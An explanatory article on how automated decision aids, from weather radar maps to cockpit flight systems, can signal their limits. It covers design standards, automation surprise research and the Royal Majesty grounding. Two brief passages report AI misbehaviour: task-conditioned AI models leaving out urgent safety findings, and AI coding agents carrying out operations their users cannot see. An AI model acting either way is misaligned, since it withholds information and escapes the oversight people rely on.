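# How automated decision aids can show users their limits

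## What does it mean for an automated aid to show its limits?

An automated decision aid is a system that gathers, filters or interprets information, or recommends an action, for a person who decides. One example is the rain map in a phone's weather app. It turns echoes from weather radars into coloured patches over a street map, and a user who sees no colour over their location will probably leave the umbrella at home. But a blank patch can mean either that there is no rain or that the rain is out of the radar's reach. The beam points slightly upward and the ground curves away beneath it, so 150 kilometres from the antenna even the lowest beam of a typical radar passes more than two kilometres above the ground, higher than much of the drizzle that falls from low cloud. If the map draws both cases the same way, the user cannot tell them apart.

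Someone who guesses wrong about drizzle gets a wet coat, but pilots, drivers, control-room staff and doctors face the same ambiguity with more at stake. Standards writers in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight have set down the principle that an aid should make clear what it cannot detect, calculate or show, as well as what it has found.

The operator is the person who uses the aid and must act on what it shows. A limit is a boundary on what the aid can detect, calculate or display correctly, even when nothing is broken. A limit indication is anything on the interface that shows the operator that a limit exists or is near, or that the aid has passed it. Grey shading over the areas without radar coverage would be a limit indication on the rain map.

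A mental model is the operator's understanding of how the system works and what it will do. A user who thinks the rain map shows all the rain has a wrong mental model, and a blank screen will not correct it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an aid's output, or its silence, without checking other evidence. The *Human Factors Design Standard*, published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2003, divides the resulting errors into errors of omission, in which people fail to notice a problem when the automation fails, and errors of commission, in which they accept an automated decision without cross-checking it. Unmarked limits mostly lead to errors of omission, since the misleading output is a blank. The aim of showing limits is appropriate reliance, which means using the aid when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong.

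### Limits, faults, degraded states and modes

A fault occurs when a system stops working as its makers designed it to, as when a sensor dies or a program crashes. The FAA gives the example of software that predicts conflicts between aircraft from two kinds of radar, which can fail because either radar supplies bad data or because the algorithm that combines the data malfunctions. A limit can exist even when the system is working as designed. Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021), in *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*, warn that users who do not understand what information an aid uses may trust it too much, or may conclude that it is malfunctioning when it is not.

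Fault indications therefore show users only some of an aid's limits. The FAA recommends that a system that has gone a long time without incident give some sign that it is still monitoring. This helps users rule out a fault, but it doesn't alert them to drizzle below a radar's beam, which the radar misses even when it is working perfectly.

In a degraded state, the aid still runs but with missing, poorer or backup inputs. For example, a phone that loses its satellite signal indoors may estimate its position from nearby wireless networks and still show a dot on the map, but one accurate only to the street rather than the doorway. Either a fault or the surroundings can cause a degraded state, and the aid's limits are tighter than usual while it lasts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) thought degraded digital control systems were different enough from failed ones to commission a study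 of them, and it added the resulting guidance to its interface guidelines in 2020.

A mode is a state of the system that gives inputs or displays a particular meaning or effect. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a navigation device that plans routes for drivers or for pedestrians. One-way streets constrain only the driving route, so the same destination can produce two quite different routes. Neither route is faulty, but a walker who has left the device in driving mode will get a poor one. The walker may then experience what researchers call an automation surprise, which is when an operator discovers that an automated system is behaving differently from what they expected.

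### Five kinds of limit

Limits have several origins, and the origin largely determines what a designer can do about them.

The most obvious limits are gaps in what the sensor can detect. Ultrasonic parking sensors register echoes from objects near the bumper, but a thin post or a low kerb may return an echo too weak to set off the warning tone. The driver then hears the same silence as when the space is empty.

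Data may also be missing, old or estimated. A navigation app that receives no current speeds from a road may fill in the usual speed for that day and hour and colour the road green, as it would after a live measurement. The driver then mistakes an estimate based on typical traffic for a report of current traffic.

An aid can also reach its limits in conditions it wasn't designed for. In driving automation, engineers call the conditions they designed a system to work in, such as road type, speed, weather and light, its operational design domain. On a snow-covered road, a lane-keeping camera may have a clean lens and a current image but be unable to detect lane markings because snow hides them.

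Designers sometimes limit an aid deliberately by filtering what it shows. A program that checks prescriptions for drug interactions may hide the minor ones so that doctors do not get too many alerts. A doctor who sees no alert then cannot tell whether the program found nothing or found something and hid it. This should be the easiest limit to disclose, because the program already has the information and would only need to show the number of hidden alerts.

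The hardest limits to show are those the system cannot recognise. O'Hara and colleagues describe automation that keeps the water in a tank at a set level while the tank leaks. As long as the automation can pump in enough water, the level holds and operators may not know there is a problem. During this time, a controller that measures only the level cannot detect the leak, so it cannot warn them.

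The limits that an aid cannot recognise overlap with the other kinds on the list. Software can flag an old traffic speed by its time stamp, and a camera program can register that it finds no lane markings. But a parking sensor that gets no echo from a post has no signal that it missed something.

### How the FAA states the principle

The FAA wrote its standard for the systems it acquires and develops, including air traffic control systems. Together, four rules in the automation chapter of the 2003 edition amount to the principle that an aid should show its limits.

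| Rule (2003) | What the system should do | Source that the FAA cites | Number in the 2016 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.12.1 | Indicate that data are "incomplete, missing, unreliable, or invalid", or that it "is relying on backup data" | A 1998 style guide for aviation computer interfaces | 5.1.12.1 |
| 3.14.14 | "alert the user when a problem or situation is beyond its capability" | NUREG-0700 (1996) | 5.1.14.14 |
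| 3.14.16 | "estimate and indicate the certainty of analysis", with the rationale for the estimate | NUREG-0700 (1996) | 5.1.14.16 |
| 3.14.17 | Keep the data behind derived or processed information "either visible or accessible for verification" | Charles Billings's 1996 guidelines for NASA | 5.1.14.17 |

Rule 3.12.1 covers degraded states and data that are missing, estimated or unreliable (the heading says "uncertain"). Rule 3.14.14 can be applied to conditions outside the design range. Rule 3.14.16 calls for a display of how likely the aid's current output is to be correct, which designers now often call a confidence display. Such a display is hard to build. O'Hara and colleagues concluded that there was no easy answer to how automation's reliability should be measured and shown, especially for aids that assess a situation or plan a response.

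Access to the underlying data, under rule 3.14.17, is the only one of these safeguards that can still work when the system cannot detect its own limit, because the operator does the checking. In the leaking tank example, an operator who can see the pump running hard while the water level stays steady has a clue to the leak that the level alone would not give. O'Hara and colleagues make a similar recommendation, which is to display the automation together with the parts of the plant it acts on. But this safeguard cannot supply data that no sensor picked up, and the FAA lets designers hold back non-critical data until the user requests them, which a user who suspects nothing may not do.

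None of the four rules is specifically about filtering. The FAA counts filtering as part of information automation, which is the category rule 3.12.1 belongs to, and a designer could read "incomplete" to include items that the display hides. Another could just as easily decide that a filtered list is complete for its purpose.

All four rules use "should", which in standards usually marks a recommendation. The FAA used "shall", which usually marks a requirement, when it wrote that failures of the automation shall be "unambiguously obvious to the user". Yet the situations for which the FAA recommends decision aids include those in which "limited data results in uncertainty", where an unmarked gap is most likely.

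The two rules on capability and certainty come from NUREG-0700, a set of guidelines that the NRC's staff use to review the screens, controls and alarms of nuclear power plants. One part covers computerized operator support systems, the nuclear industry's name for programs that help operators with tasks such as assessing the state of the plant. NUREG-0700 is still in use, and the NRC published its fourth revision, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. The other two rules come from aviation.

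The current edition, the FAA's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016), keeps the 2003 text of all four rules under new numbers, though the two nuclear rules now cite the 2002 revision of NUREG-0700. The wording may have lasted partly because the rules state a goal but no method. They do not specify how old data must be before the aid marks them, how prominent the mark should be, or how an aid should determine that a problem is beyond its capability. The FAA leaves such matters to "expert professional judgment".

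In 2021, Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, who work at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, drafted a proposed replacement for the automation chapter, though the 2016 edition remains in force. They would keep the rules on missing data, capability and access to data, and split the rule on certainty in two. The rationale, which explains the estimate of certainty in the FAA's text, would instead explain the recommendation itself, including whether "required information was not available". They would also add a rule headed "Make limitations of resolutions known", under which an aid should make users aware of the information it uses and the rules it uses to select and rank solutions. Their example of missing information is weather, which a controller would consider but the aid may not have access to.

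Standards writers still restate the principle, though not often. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, July 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into 21 categories. One category, "Decision Aid Limitation", covers alerts that an aid cannot help because it lacks data or was not designed for the problem. According to the paper, these alerts are meant to let the operator supply the data or promptly try something else. The paper's example, from a 2023 NASA standard, is nearly identical to the FAA's rule 3.14.14, except that NASA's decision aids "shall notify" the operator, while the FAA's "should alert" the user.

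Only three of the 361 requirements fell into that category. Mavridou and colleagues then applied the taxonomy to another 448 requirements, from 19 other sources in six fields including aviation, healthcare and defence, and found none in the category. They call this a genuine specification gap, and group it with other matters at the edge of normal operation that few requirements address, such as recovery from failure and manual override.

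The count should be treated with caution because the second set of sources was a purposive sample, and about half were papers from a single robotics conference. Other headings also include related requirements. For instance, "System Status Visibility" had 35 requirements in the first set and 40 in the second, and the NASA requirement that the researchers quote for it includes an assessment of uncertainty. Still, the specific requirement that an aid announce when a problem is beyond it seems to be rare.

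### Fixed limits and live limits

Some of an aid's limits are fixed. Engineers know before a product ships where a radar's beam runs too high, which drugs a database leaves out and how small an object a sensor can register. A manual can list these limits and a training course can teach them. The FAA recommends that users learn the conditions in which automation may be unreliable and those in which it performs well, but adds that recognising these conditions may be extra work. Cardosi and colleagues' rule on the information an aid uses is also mostly about fixed limits, and they accept training as a substitute where the interface does not show those limits.

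Other limits arise during use, such as when a data feed stops, a sensor drops out, or snow covers the road. The system has to show these limits as they arise, because a driver looking at the screen at 8:40 can't learn from a manual that the traffic speeds date from 8:15. O'Hara and colleagues include both needs among their general principles, saying that operators should understand the automation's limitations and that the automation should communicate "in a timely way" when a changed situation makes it unreliable.

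In practice the two overlap, because an operator can move towards a fixed boundary. A car's manual may state that lane keeping needs visible markings, but a driver on a wet road at night still has to notice that the markings have disappeared, remember the manual's warning and realise that it applies, while driving. If software can detect that the boundary has been crossed, a live indication spares the driver that work. If it cannot, as with the parking sensor and the post, the driver can rely only on the general warning and on looking over their shoulder.

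An aid can also show a fixed limit on screen, not just in the manual. Hardly anyone reads a weather app's manual, but the gap in the radar's coverage is known in advance, so the app could permanently shade it grey on the map, where users already look for rain.

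## Why are operators surprised when automation reaches a limit it has not signalled?

The navigation app from the previous section can produce a small automation surprise. When the live data stop, the app switches to typical speeds without any input from the driver, and the road on the screen stays green. The driver goes on believing that the colour shows current traffic until they see brake lights ahead.

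Automation surprises in airliner cockpits are most likely when three factors coincide, according to *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), which restates a 1997 account by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings. The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their mental model of how it works in different situations, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews usually notice the mismatch between what they expect and what the automation is doing from the aircraft's odd behaviour rather than from their displays. For example, the aircraft may fly past the point where it should have started to descend, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

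### How a limit stays hidden

In a 1987 report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary accounts of incidents, an airline captain described a fuel leak at 35,000 feet. As one wing grew lighter, the autopilot kept the aircraft level by turning the control wheel further and further. A crew that takes level flight as a sign that all is well would have thought the aircraft was fine. The wheel's slowly changing angle was a clue to the problem, but none of the three crew members noticed it at first.

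This crew discovered the leak because the flight engineer saw the fuel level falling in a tank that should not have been feeding the engines. The captain then noticed the angle of the wheel and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot, and the aircraft, which was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, began to roll. Two years earlier, the crew of a China Airlines 747 had not realised that their autopilot was compensating for a failing engine until it could no longer do so and the aircraft rolled into a dive.

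In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argues that automation causes trouble mainly when it gives people too little feedback. He compares a captain who hands control to the autopilot with one who hands it to a first officer flying by hand. The autopilot makes larger and larger corrections without reporting them. A first officer making the same corrections would probably mention them, and the captain would start looking for the reason.

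Norman acknowledges, though, that human colleagues don't always speak up. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. The other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. Norman compares this with a real crash in 1979, in which a first officer paid little attention to the captain's silence because that captain rarely answered anyway. Silence from a person or a machine is a poor warning if they are also silent when everything is normal.

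In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the change it causes, so that the trend becomes apparent only when it is beyond control. The pump in the previous section's water tank hid the leak this way. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automation also monitor the variables it controls for unusual movements. Engineers of the time admired people for degrading gracefully, meaning that their performance declines gradually under strain instead of collapsing. Bainbridge thought this a bad model for machines because gradual failures are harder to monitor, and wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

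Weak feedback also helps preserve the gap in the operator's mental model. Norman points out that people can update their model of an automated system only through feedback. A driver who meets no traffic jam during a data outage learns nothing about the outage, and may become more confident that green means live data. Many unmarked limits usually cause no harm, so an operator can hold the wrong model for years.

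### What a blank screen is worth

Suppose a hazard is present on 10% of occasions and an aid never gives a false alarm. The aid detects 95% of hazards in good conditions but only 30% in poor conditions, such as fog in front of a camera. Its display does not indicate the change.

| Out of 1,000 occasions | Good conditions | Poor conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards present | 100 | 100 |
| Hazards the aid detects | 95 | 30 |
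| Hazards the aid misses | 5 | 70 |
| Blank screens | 905 | 970 |
| Chance of a hazard when the screen is blank | 5 ÷ 905 = 0.6% | 70 ÷ 970 = 7.2% |

In general, if *p* is how often the hazard occurs and *d* is the share of hazards that the aid detects, the chance that a hazard is present when the screen is blank is *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*). The blank screen looks the same in both conditions, but the risk is thirteen times higher in poor conditions. The aid's blank screen is then barely better than having no aid, since an operator without an aid would face a risk of 10%.

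The example assumes that hazards are equally common in both conditions, but often they aren't, because the weather that impairs a sensor can also make driving or flying more dangerous. If the hazard were present on 20% of occasions in fog, the probability of it being present when the screen is blank would be 14.9%.

Operators would not learn the difference from experience unless they could tell the two conditions apart. If conditions are poor one time in ten and hazards are again equally common in good and poor conditions, the aid would miss 115 hazards over 10,000 occasions, 70 of them in poor conditions. An operator who kept a perfect tally would learn that a hazard is present about 1.3% of the time when the screen is blank, but in fog the risk is more than five times that average.

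The operator might notice that alerts have become rarer, since the aid gives 30 alerts per 1,000 occasions in poor conditions and 95 in good ones. But fewer hazards would also produce fewer alerts, so the operator could easily conclude that hazards have become rarer when the aid is missing more of them.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes a similar drop in detection, caused by the system's instructions instead of the weather. When given a specific task, the AI models it describes omit safety-critical signals that they would otherwise report. A clinician who asks such a model one question about a scan may get a good answer but no mention of a second, more urgent finding. The paper predicts that automation bias will keep the clinician from finding the omission independently. This prediction is inferred from earlier research on clinicians, but it fits the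 arithmetic, since the narrower task lowers the detection rate without making the answer look incomplete.

### Why operators stop checking

In the example, an operator who checked behind every blank screen would find one hazard per 181 checks in good conditions and one per 14 in poor conditions. The operator is tempted to stop checking, which may be sensible in good conditions if checking takes a lot of time or effort and the hazard is minor. Skipping the checks is much riskier in fog, but the operator gets no cue to resume them.

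Researchers call this reduced checking "complacency". In 2010, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined it with the closely related concept of automation bias in one model. In their account, when an aid works well for a long time, people trust it too much and pay less attention to other evidence. The potential for complacency grows as long as nothing contradicts the aid. The model allows for both conscious and unconscious responses, so operators may become complacent without deciding to stop checking.

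Bainbridge argues that even a conscientious operator would struggle to monitor an automated system. Laboratory studies of vigilance found that highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm isn't working.

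Operators may also lack the means to judge the output. Engineers often install a computer because it can decide faster than a person and use more information, so the person can't check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge concludes that operators can at most judge whether the results seem acceptable. Incomplete results will often seem acceptable if nothing marks what is missing.

Surprise is harder to recover from after a long period of passive monitoring. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled industrial plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from automation has to act before they have that knowledge. They may also be out of practice, and the situation is probably unusual, because otherwise the automation would still be in control.

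### What pilots reported, and what they did in simulators

Most of the evidence on automation surprise comes from airline pilots using the flight management system. Pilots enter a route into this computer, which can then fly the route, changing modes on the way. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, reported a survey, observations and a simulator experiment, all on the Boeing 737-300.

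Of 887 pilots surveyed at one airline, 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Earlier experience in a similar cockpit seemed to help. Among pilots without it, 72% were still surprised, compared with 42% of the much smaller group who had it. Because only 15% of the pilots replied, those who had been surprised may be overrepresented.

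In one of the incidents the pilots described, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not changed the cruising altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have begun its descent, it stayed level. Its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots worked out the cause. They then started the descent, which the computer made so steep that it triggered an alert at air traffic control.

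Sarter watched ten crews of experienced pilots during 15 training sessions on the 737-300. The crews soon learned standard operations, but even in the last sessions many had trouble with unfamiliar situations. Some could describe how the automatic throttle behaved in a normal take-off but could not apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

The researchers then built these difficulties into a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen of the 20 pilots had experience of the aircraft, and the other six were finishing their training. Before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abort at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic system will push the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting it, and one of the four who did thought it was merely standard procedure.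 Because the pilots were only describing an abort, some who omitted the step might have felt the throttles move and reacted in a real one, but they would have been learning how the system works at a dangerous time.

Another event in the flight resembles an unsignalled limit more closely. During the final descent, the researchers cut the signal for the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The aircraft kept descending at the same rate. The glideslope indicator and guidance bars disappeared from the main display, and a warning flag appeared only on a small standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the main display. Sarter and Woods concluded that "cueing by absence" may be a poor way to indicate a problem. They did not time each pilot, so the experiment can't show how long pilots typically took to notice.

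Many of the pilots also did not know the consequences of the loss. Just over half correctly described them for the altitude where it happened, and only 15% knew how they would differ below 1,500 feet. One participant commented afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this". Sarter and Woods suspected that pilots overestimate their understanding because they can get through almost every flight with a few familiar methods. If so, surveys would undercount the problem, since pilots can't report gaps in their knowledge that they haven't found.

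In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) found that mode errors and surprises still occurred in a newer aircraft, the Airbus A320, whose automation was among the most advanced of its time. In their full simulation, pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to intervene late or not at all when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods thought the system's greater autonomy might be one reason.

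Later work looked at what pilots do once something has gone wrong. Twelve Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew a one-hour scenario with a copilot who was working with the researchers. The scenario included three tasks and events likely to lead pilots into errors. Nikolic and Sarter (2005), in *Beyond Automation Surprises*, found that the design of the feedback delayed detection of disturbances and so made them more severe. Pilots rarely tried to diagnose the cause, partly because they knew too little about the system and partly because they had no time. *Flight Deck Disturbance Management* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2007) adds that pilots often relied on high levels of automation to deal with the consequences. Even so, they generally completed the scenario successfully.

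Incident reports cover a wider range of situations than a simulator can. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) examined reports that US airline crews filed about events in 2012 and found 234 in which the automation surprised the crew. In 149 of them (64%), the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Woods and Sarter had described a similar pattern seventeen years earlier. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when the crew is busy and has less height and time to spare.

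Air traffic controllers noticed the problem before the pilots, or at the same time, in 20% of the reported cases, and in 69% of those where the aircraft had strayed from its course. The reports were voluntary, and crews may be more likely to file one after a controller has caught an error, so these percentages probably overstate how often pilots need outside help.

Researchers do not appear to have repeated the original surveys and experiments in 2025 or 2026, but they have studied related questions. In 2025, Ko, Vlaskamp and colleagues surveyed 92 commercial, military and private pilots about the events that startle or surprise them, in *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events*. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) describes a simulator experiment with events that were either sudden and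 threatening or hard to explain, including an engine failure. Both studies concern surprise in general, not just surprise at automation. *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck* (Mohrmann and Field, 2017) is more relevant to automation. It describes an experiment that gave 14 Airbus crews an ambiguous situation to test a new problem-solving strategy. Mohrmann and Field revised the paper in June 2026, but the experiment dates from a European project in 2015.

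*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) draws on the research on pilots' awareness of modes to examine public incidents in which people lost control of AI coding agents, which are programs that write and run code on a user's behalf. An agent may read a request, choose an operation and carry it out while the user sees only one turn of a chat, so the user may have no chance to see which operation the agent chose. Reports of coding incidents cannot show whether the cockpit findings still hold in today's aircraft.

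### Complacent pilots or poor coordination?

Researchers disagree about what causes these surprises. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute them mainly to operators trusting the automation too much and misdirecting their attention. Woods and Sarter treat people and automation as a single team, and see a surprise as a breakdown in coordination between them. They reject both "human error" and "over-automation" as explanations because each blames only one half of the team.

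The two explanations suggest different ways to prevent surprises. An airline that blames complacency will probably train pilots to check more. If coordination is the problem, better displays and a better understanding of the system should help more. Trippe and Mauro's figures can support either explanation. Pilots' actions led to the surprise in 140 of the 213 cases with an identifiable trigger, but in 101 of those 140 the pilots were responding to something else, usually an instruction from air traffic control. Only 39 cases, or 18% of the total, began with a pilot's action alone.

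De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, tried to test the two accounts against each other. For the coordination account, they used a model by Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field, in which surprise is the moment when pilots realise that what they see doesn't fit their understanding and start to revise it. De Boer and Dekker derived three pairs of predictions from the models and surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots, 180 of whom described their most recent automation surprise.

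| Question | Complacency model | Revised-understanding model | What pilots reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does trust fall after a surprise? | It may fall considerably after a single event | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, and 9% a large fall |
| Who discovers the problem? | An alerting system or the other pilot | Often the pilot alone | 89% discovered it themselves, 7% through an alerting system and 5% through the other pilot |
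| What is the main cause? | Too much trust and too little awareness of the situation | Not knowing enough about the automation in context | "System malfunction" was a cause in 63% of events |

De Boer and Dekker concluded that all three results favour the second model. The results count against the idea that most pilots think they trusted the automation too much. But the survey is a weaker test of what caused the surprises than that conclusion suggests.

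A pilot who still trusts a system after it has behaved unexpectedly may be complacent, or may have understood what happened and rightly decided that it was harmless. The survey's finding on trust cannot distinguish between these cases. De Boer and Dekker also note that earlier research has found no strong link between poor monitoring and how much people say they trust automation.

The figures on discovery are also incomplete, because pilots can report only the surprises that somebody discovered. The 89% figure does not show whether pilots spotted the problem on a display or felt the aircraft do something odd, and this distinction matters most for judging the feedback.

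Pilots could choose several causes for each event, and gave 315 in all for the 180 events. De Boer and Dekker report the 63% for malfunction as a share of events but the 12% for too much trust as a share of all the causes given, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Thirty-eight pilots named too much trust, which is 21% of events. De Boer and Dekker also give 19% for lack of knowledge about aircraft systems, without making clear which total they used. If it is also a share of events, pilots blamed too much trust about as often as lack of knowledge. Pilots also rated how often each factor plays a part in surprises generally, on a scale from 1 to 6. Lack of knowledge scored 3.1 and too much trust 2.9, which is a small difference on which to choose between theories.

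The case for the second model therefore depends heavily on how one interprets "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker argue that aircraft systems are too reliable to break down this often, so most of these pilots probably misunderstood a system that was working as designed. This is plausible, but some of the malfunctions may have been real. Trippe and Mauro attributed 24% of their cases to the automation or another aircraft system, though few reports contained enough detail to confirm a fault.

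Unsignalled limits could also account for some of the survey answers, since users can mistake a limit for a malfunction, as Cardosi and colleagues warned. A pilot whose system had lost an input or reached a limit without signalling it might well tick "malfunction", and the survey had no separate option for such cases.

The two accounts are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. Parasuraman and Manzey judge operators against an ideal way of dividing their attention. For the operator with the blank screen, that ideal depends on whether the aid is detecting 95% of hazards or 30%, which the display doesn't show. Someone who checks too little in fog is complacent by that standard, but could meet it only with the missing information. Reduced checking and weak feedback can therefore contribute to the same failure, and an alert operator may still need the better display.

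De Boer and Dekker would drop the word "complacency", which they think explains nothing and only blames the operator. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), published on Dekker's website, likewise treats the variability of human behaviour as an asset that most human-factors solutions depend on. The word still describes something real, since people check reliable systems less. But calling a pilot complacent after an incident doesn't show that anything in the cockpit gave them a reason to check more.

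Surprises of this kind are common but seldom dangerous. *Automation surprise*, by De Boer and Hurts, uses the same survey to estimate that a pilot experiences about three a year. In 90% of the events the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage.

### How much of this evidence is about limits?

Very little of the evidence directly concerns unsignalled limits. Most of the pilots' difficulties involved data entry, how the system calculates a descent, or mode confusion, which means not knowing which mode the automation was in or what it would do next.

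In Sarter and Woods's survey, only three of about 200 reported problems concerned partial failures, in which pilots could not tell which parts of the system were still working. Another 28 concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. In most of these, the aircraft was climbing or descending too steeply to keep a safe speed, so the automation switched modes to protect it. The original mode had in a sense reached a limit, but it was a limit on how the aircraft could fly, not on what the automation could detect. Even if all 28 are counted as cases of automation reaching a limit, the two groups together make up only about 15% of the reports.

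Trippe and Mauro's cases do not fit neatly into the two groups either. In ten of the 234, the surprise was an unexpected mode change, and in 11, part of the automatic flight system froze or failed. In another 14, data disappeared unexpectedly from the flight management system. In the largest group, aircraft went off course or missed an altitude or speed, often because the pilots had programmed the system wrongly. De Boer and Dekker did not count limits separately, and Nikolic and Sarter chose events because they were likely to cause pilot errors, not because the automation could not handle them.

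The clearest experimental evidence therefore comes from the lost glideslope signal, which was tested with 20 pilots and without precise timings. Even in that case, the aircraft detected the fault and showed a flag on the standby instrument. Operators have less information when a sensor misses a hazard and registers nothing.

Because of this difference, the pilot studies probably understate how hard unsignalled limits are to notice. In most cases of mode confusion, pilots missed information that was available in the cockpit. They would be unlikely to do better with no indication at all, unless they could detect the limit from another instrument or from conditions outside. The studies are a much poorer guide to how often the problem arises. De Boer and Hurts's figure of three surprises a year includes mode confusion, wrong inputs and real faults, and omits every limit that a pilot passed without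 finding out.

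## What happened in accidents where the limits were not shown?

The pilot studies mostly describe automation that did something its users did not expect. Accident investigators have documented a rarer and more serious problem, in which an aid stopped working properly and its users carried on as if it still worked. Their reports are more detailed than a survey can be, because investigators recover recordings, test the equipment and question the crew.

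### The Royal Majesty's lost satellites

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The next night it ran aground on a shoal ten nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

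The ship took its position from GPS satellites. About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable came loose at its connector and the receiver lost the satellite signals. It switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The estimate did not account for the wind and current, which pushed the ship west at an average of about half a knot for more than 33 hours.

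The receiver signalled the change with a series of chirps like those of a digital watch, lasting one second in all, and then kept two abbreviations on its small screen. DR stood for dead reckoning, and SOL meant that the receiver could not calculate a position from satellites. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), who retell the voyage from the crew's point of view in *On Your Watch*, note that these letters were about a sixth of the size of the position figures, and that the receiver sat on a chart table behind a curtain at the back of the bridge. The position figures looked the same as they had before the change. The receiver also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

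The officers spent most of each watch at a console further forward, where a radar screen showed the ship on a map of its planned route. The screen gave no sign that the satellite signals had stopped, because two manufacturers had made different assumptions about how a receiver would report the loss. Raytheon programmed the receiver to keep sending estimated positions labelled as GPS and to mark them invalid with a separate status code. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot and console, had not programmed its equipment to read that code. Its designers expected a receiver without satellites to send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position. The autopilot therefore steered by the estimates as though they were satellite positions, and the map showed the ship on course.

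The officers also relied on an alarm that could not work in this situation. The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. The alarm had usually worked in the past, when the ship's superstructure briefly blocked the satellites and the GPS position jumped about. On this voyage the GPS receiver was also doing dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings as the autopilot, so the two estimates agreed while both moved further from the ship's true position. The NTSB thought the officers probably did not know about this limitation.

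The officers saw a steady map and heard no alarm, so they assumed the satellite positions were good. They plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but copied the figures from the GPS, so the chart contained the same error as the screen. Other evidence of the ship's true position was available on the second day.

| Time on 10 June | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 17:00 and 18:00 | A second receiver, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land | The chief officer testified that it put the ship about a mile from the GPS position |
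| About 18:45 | A buoy on the radar, where the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes should have been | The chief officer took it for that buoy, though glare kept him from seeing it. It was probably another buoy, about 15 miles away |
| From about 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action |
| 20:42 | A fishing boat radioed a cruise ship and gave a position well outside the traffic lanes | The NTSB could not establish whether the second officer heard the call |
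| About 21:45 | The second buoy had not appeared | The second officer told the master (the captain) that he had seen it |
| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report but took no action |

The chief officer's testimony about the Loran-C is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. If the buoy was the wrong one, the ship was probably already more than ten miles off course at 17:00. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the GPS and Loran-C receivers. The second officer said he had reported seeing a buoy he had not seen because the GPS showed the ship on track and he thought the radar might have failed to detect the buoy.

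A depth alarm might also have prevented the grounding. The crew normally set it to sound when less than three metres of water lay under the keel, but on this voyage they had left it at zero, the setting for harbours. The NTSB estimated that at the usual setting, the alarm could have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the ship ran aground.

The loose cable resulted from an attempt to fix a smaller problem. Four months earlier, the company had moved the antenna to stop brief interruptions to the satellite signal, which left the cable unprotected on a roof where crew members sometimes walked. The interruptions may also have made the officers less attentive to the letters DR and SOL, which had appeared during each one and meant little.

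The NTSB named four probable causes: the officers' overreliance on automation, the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs, the company's inadequate training, and flaws in the design of the bridge system. The officers had learned the system on the job, mostly in routine conditions, and the company had not bought the manufacturer's course. Weak international standards for training and equipment contributed to the accident.

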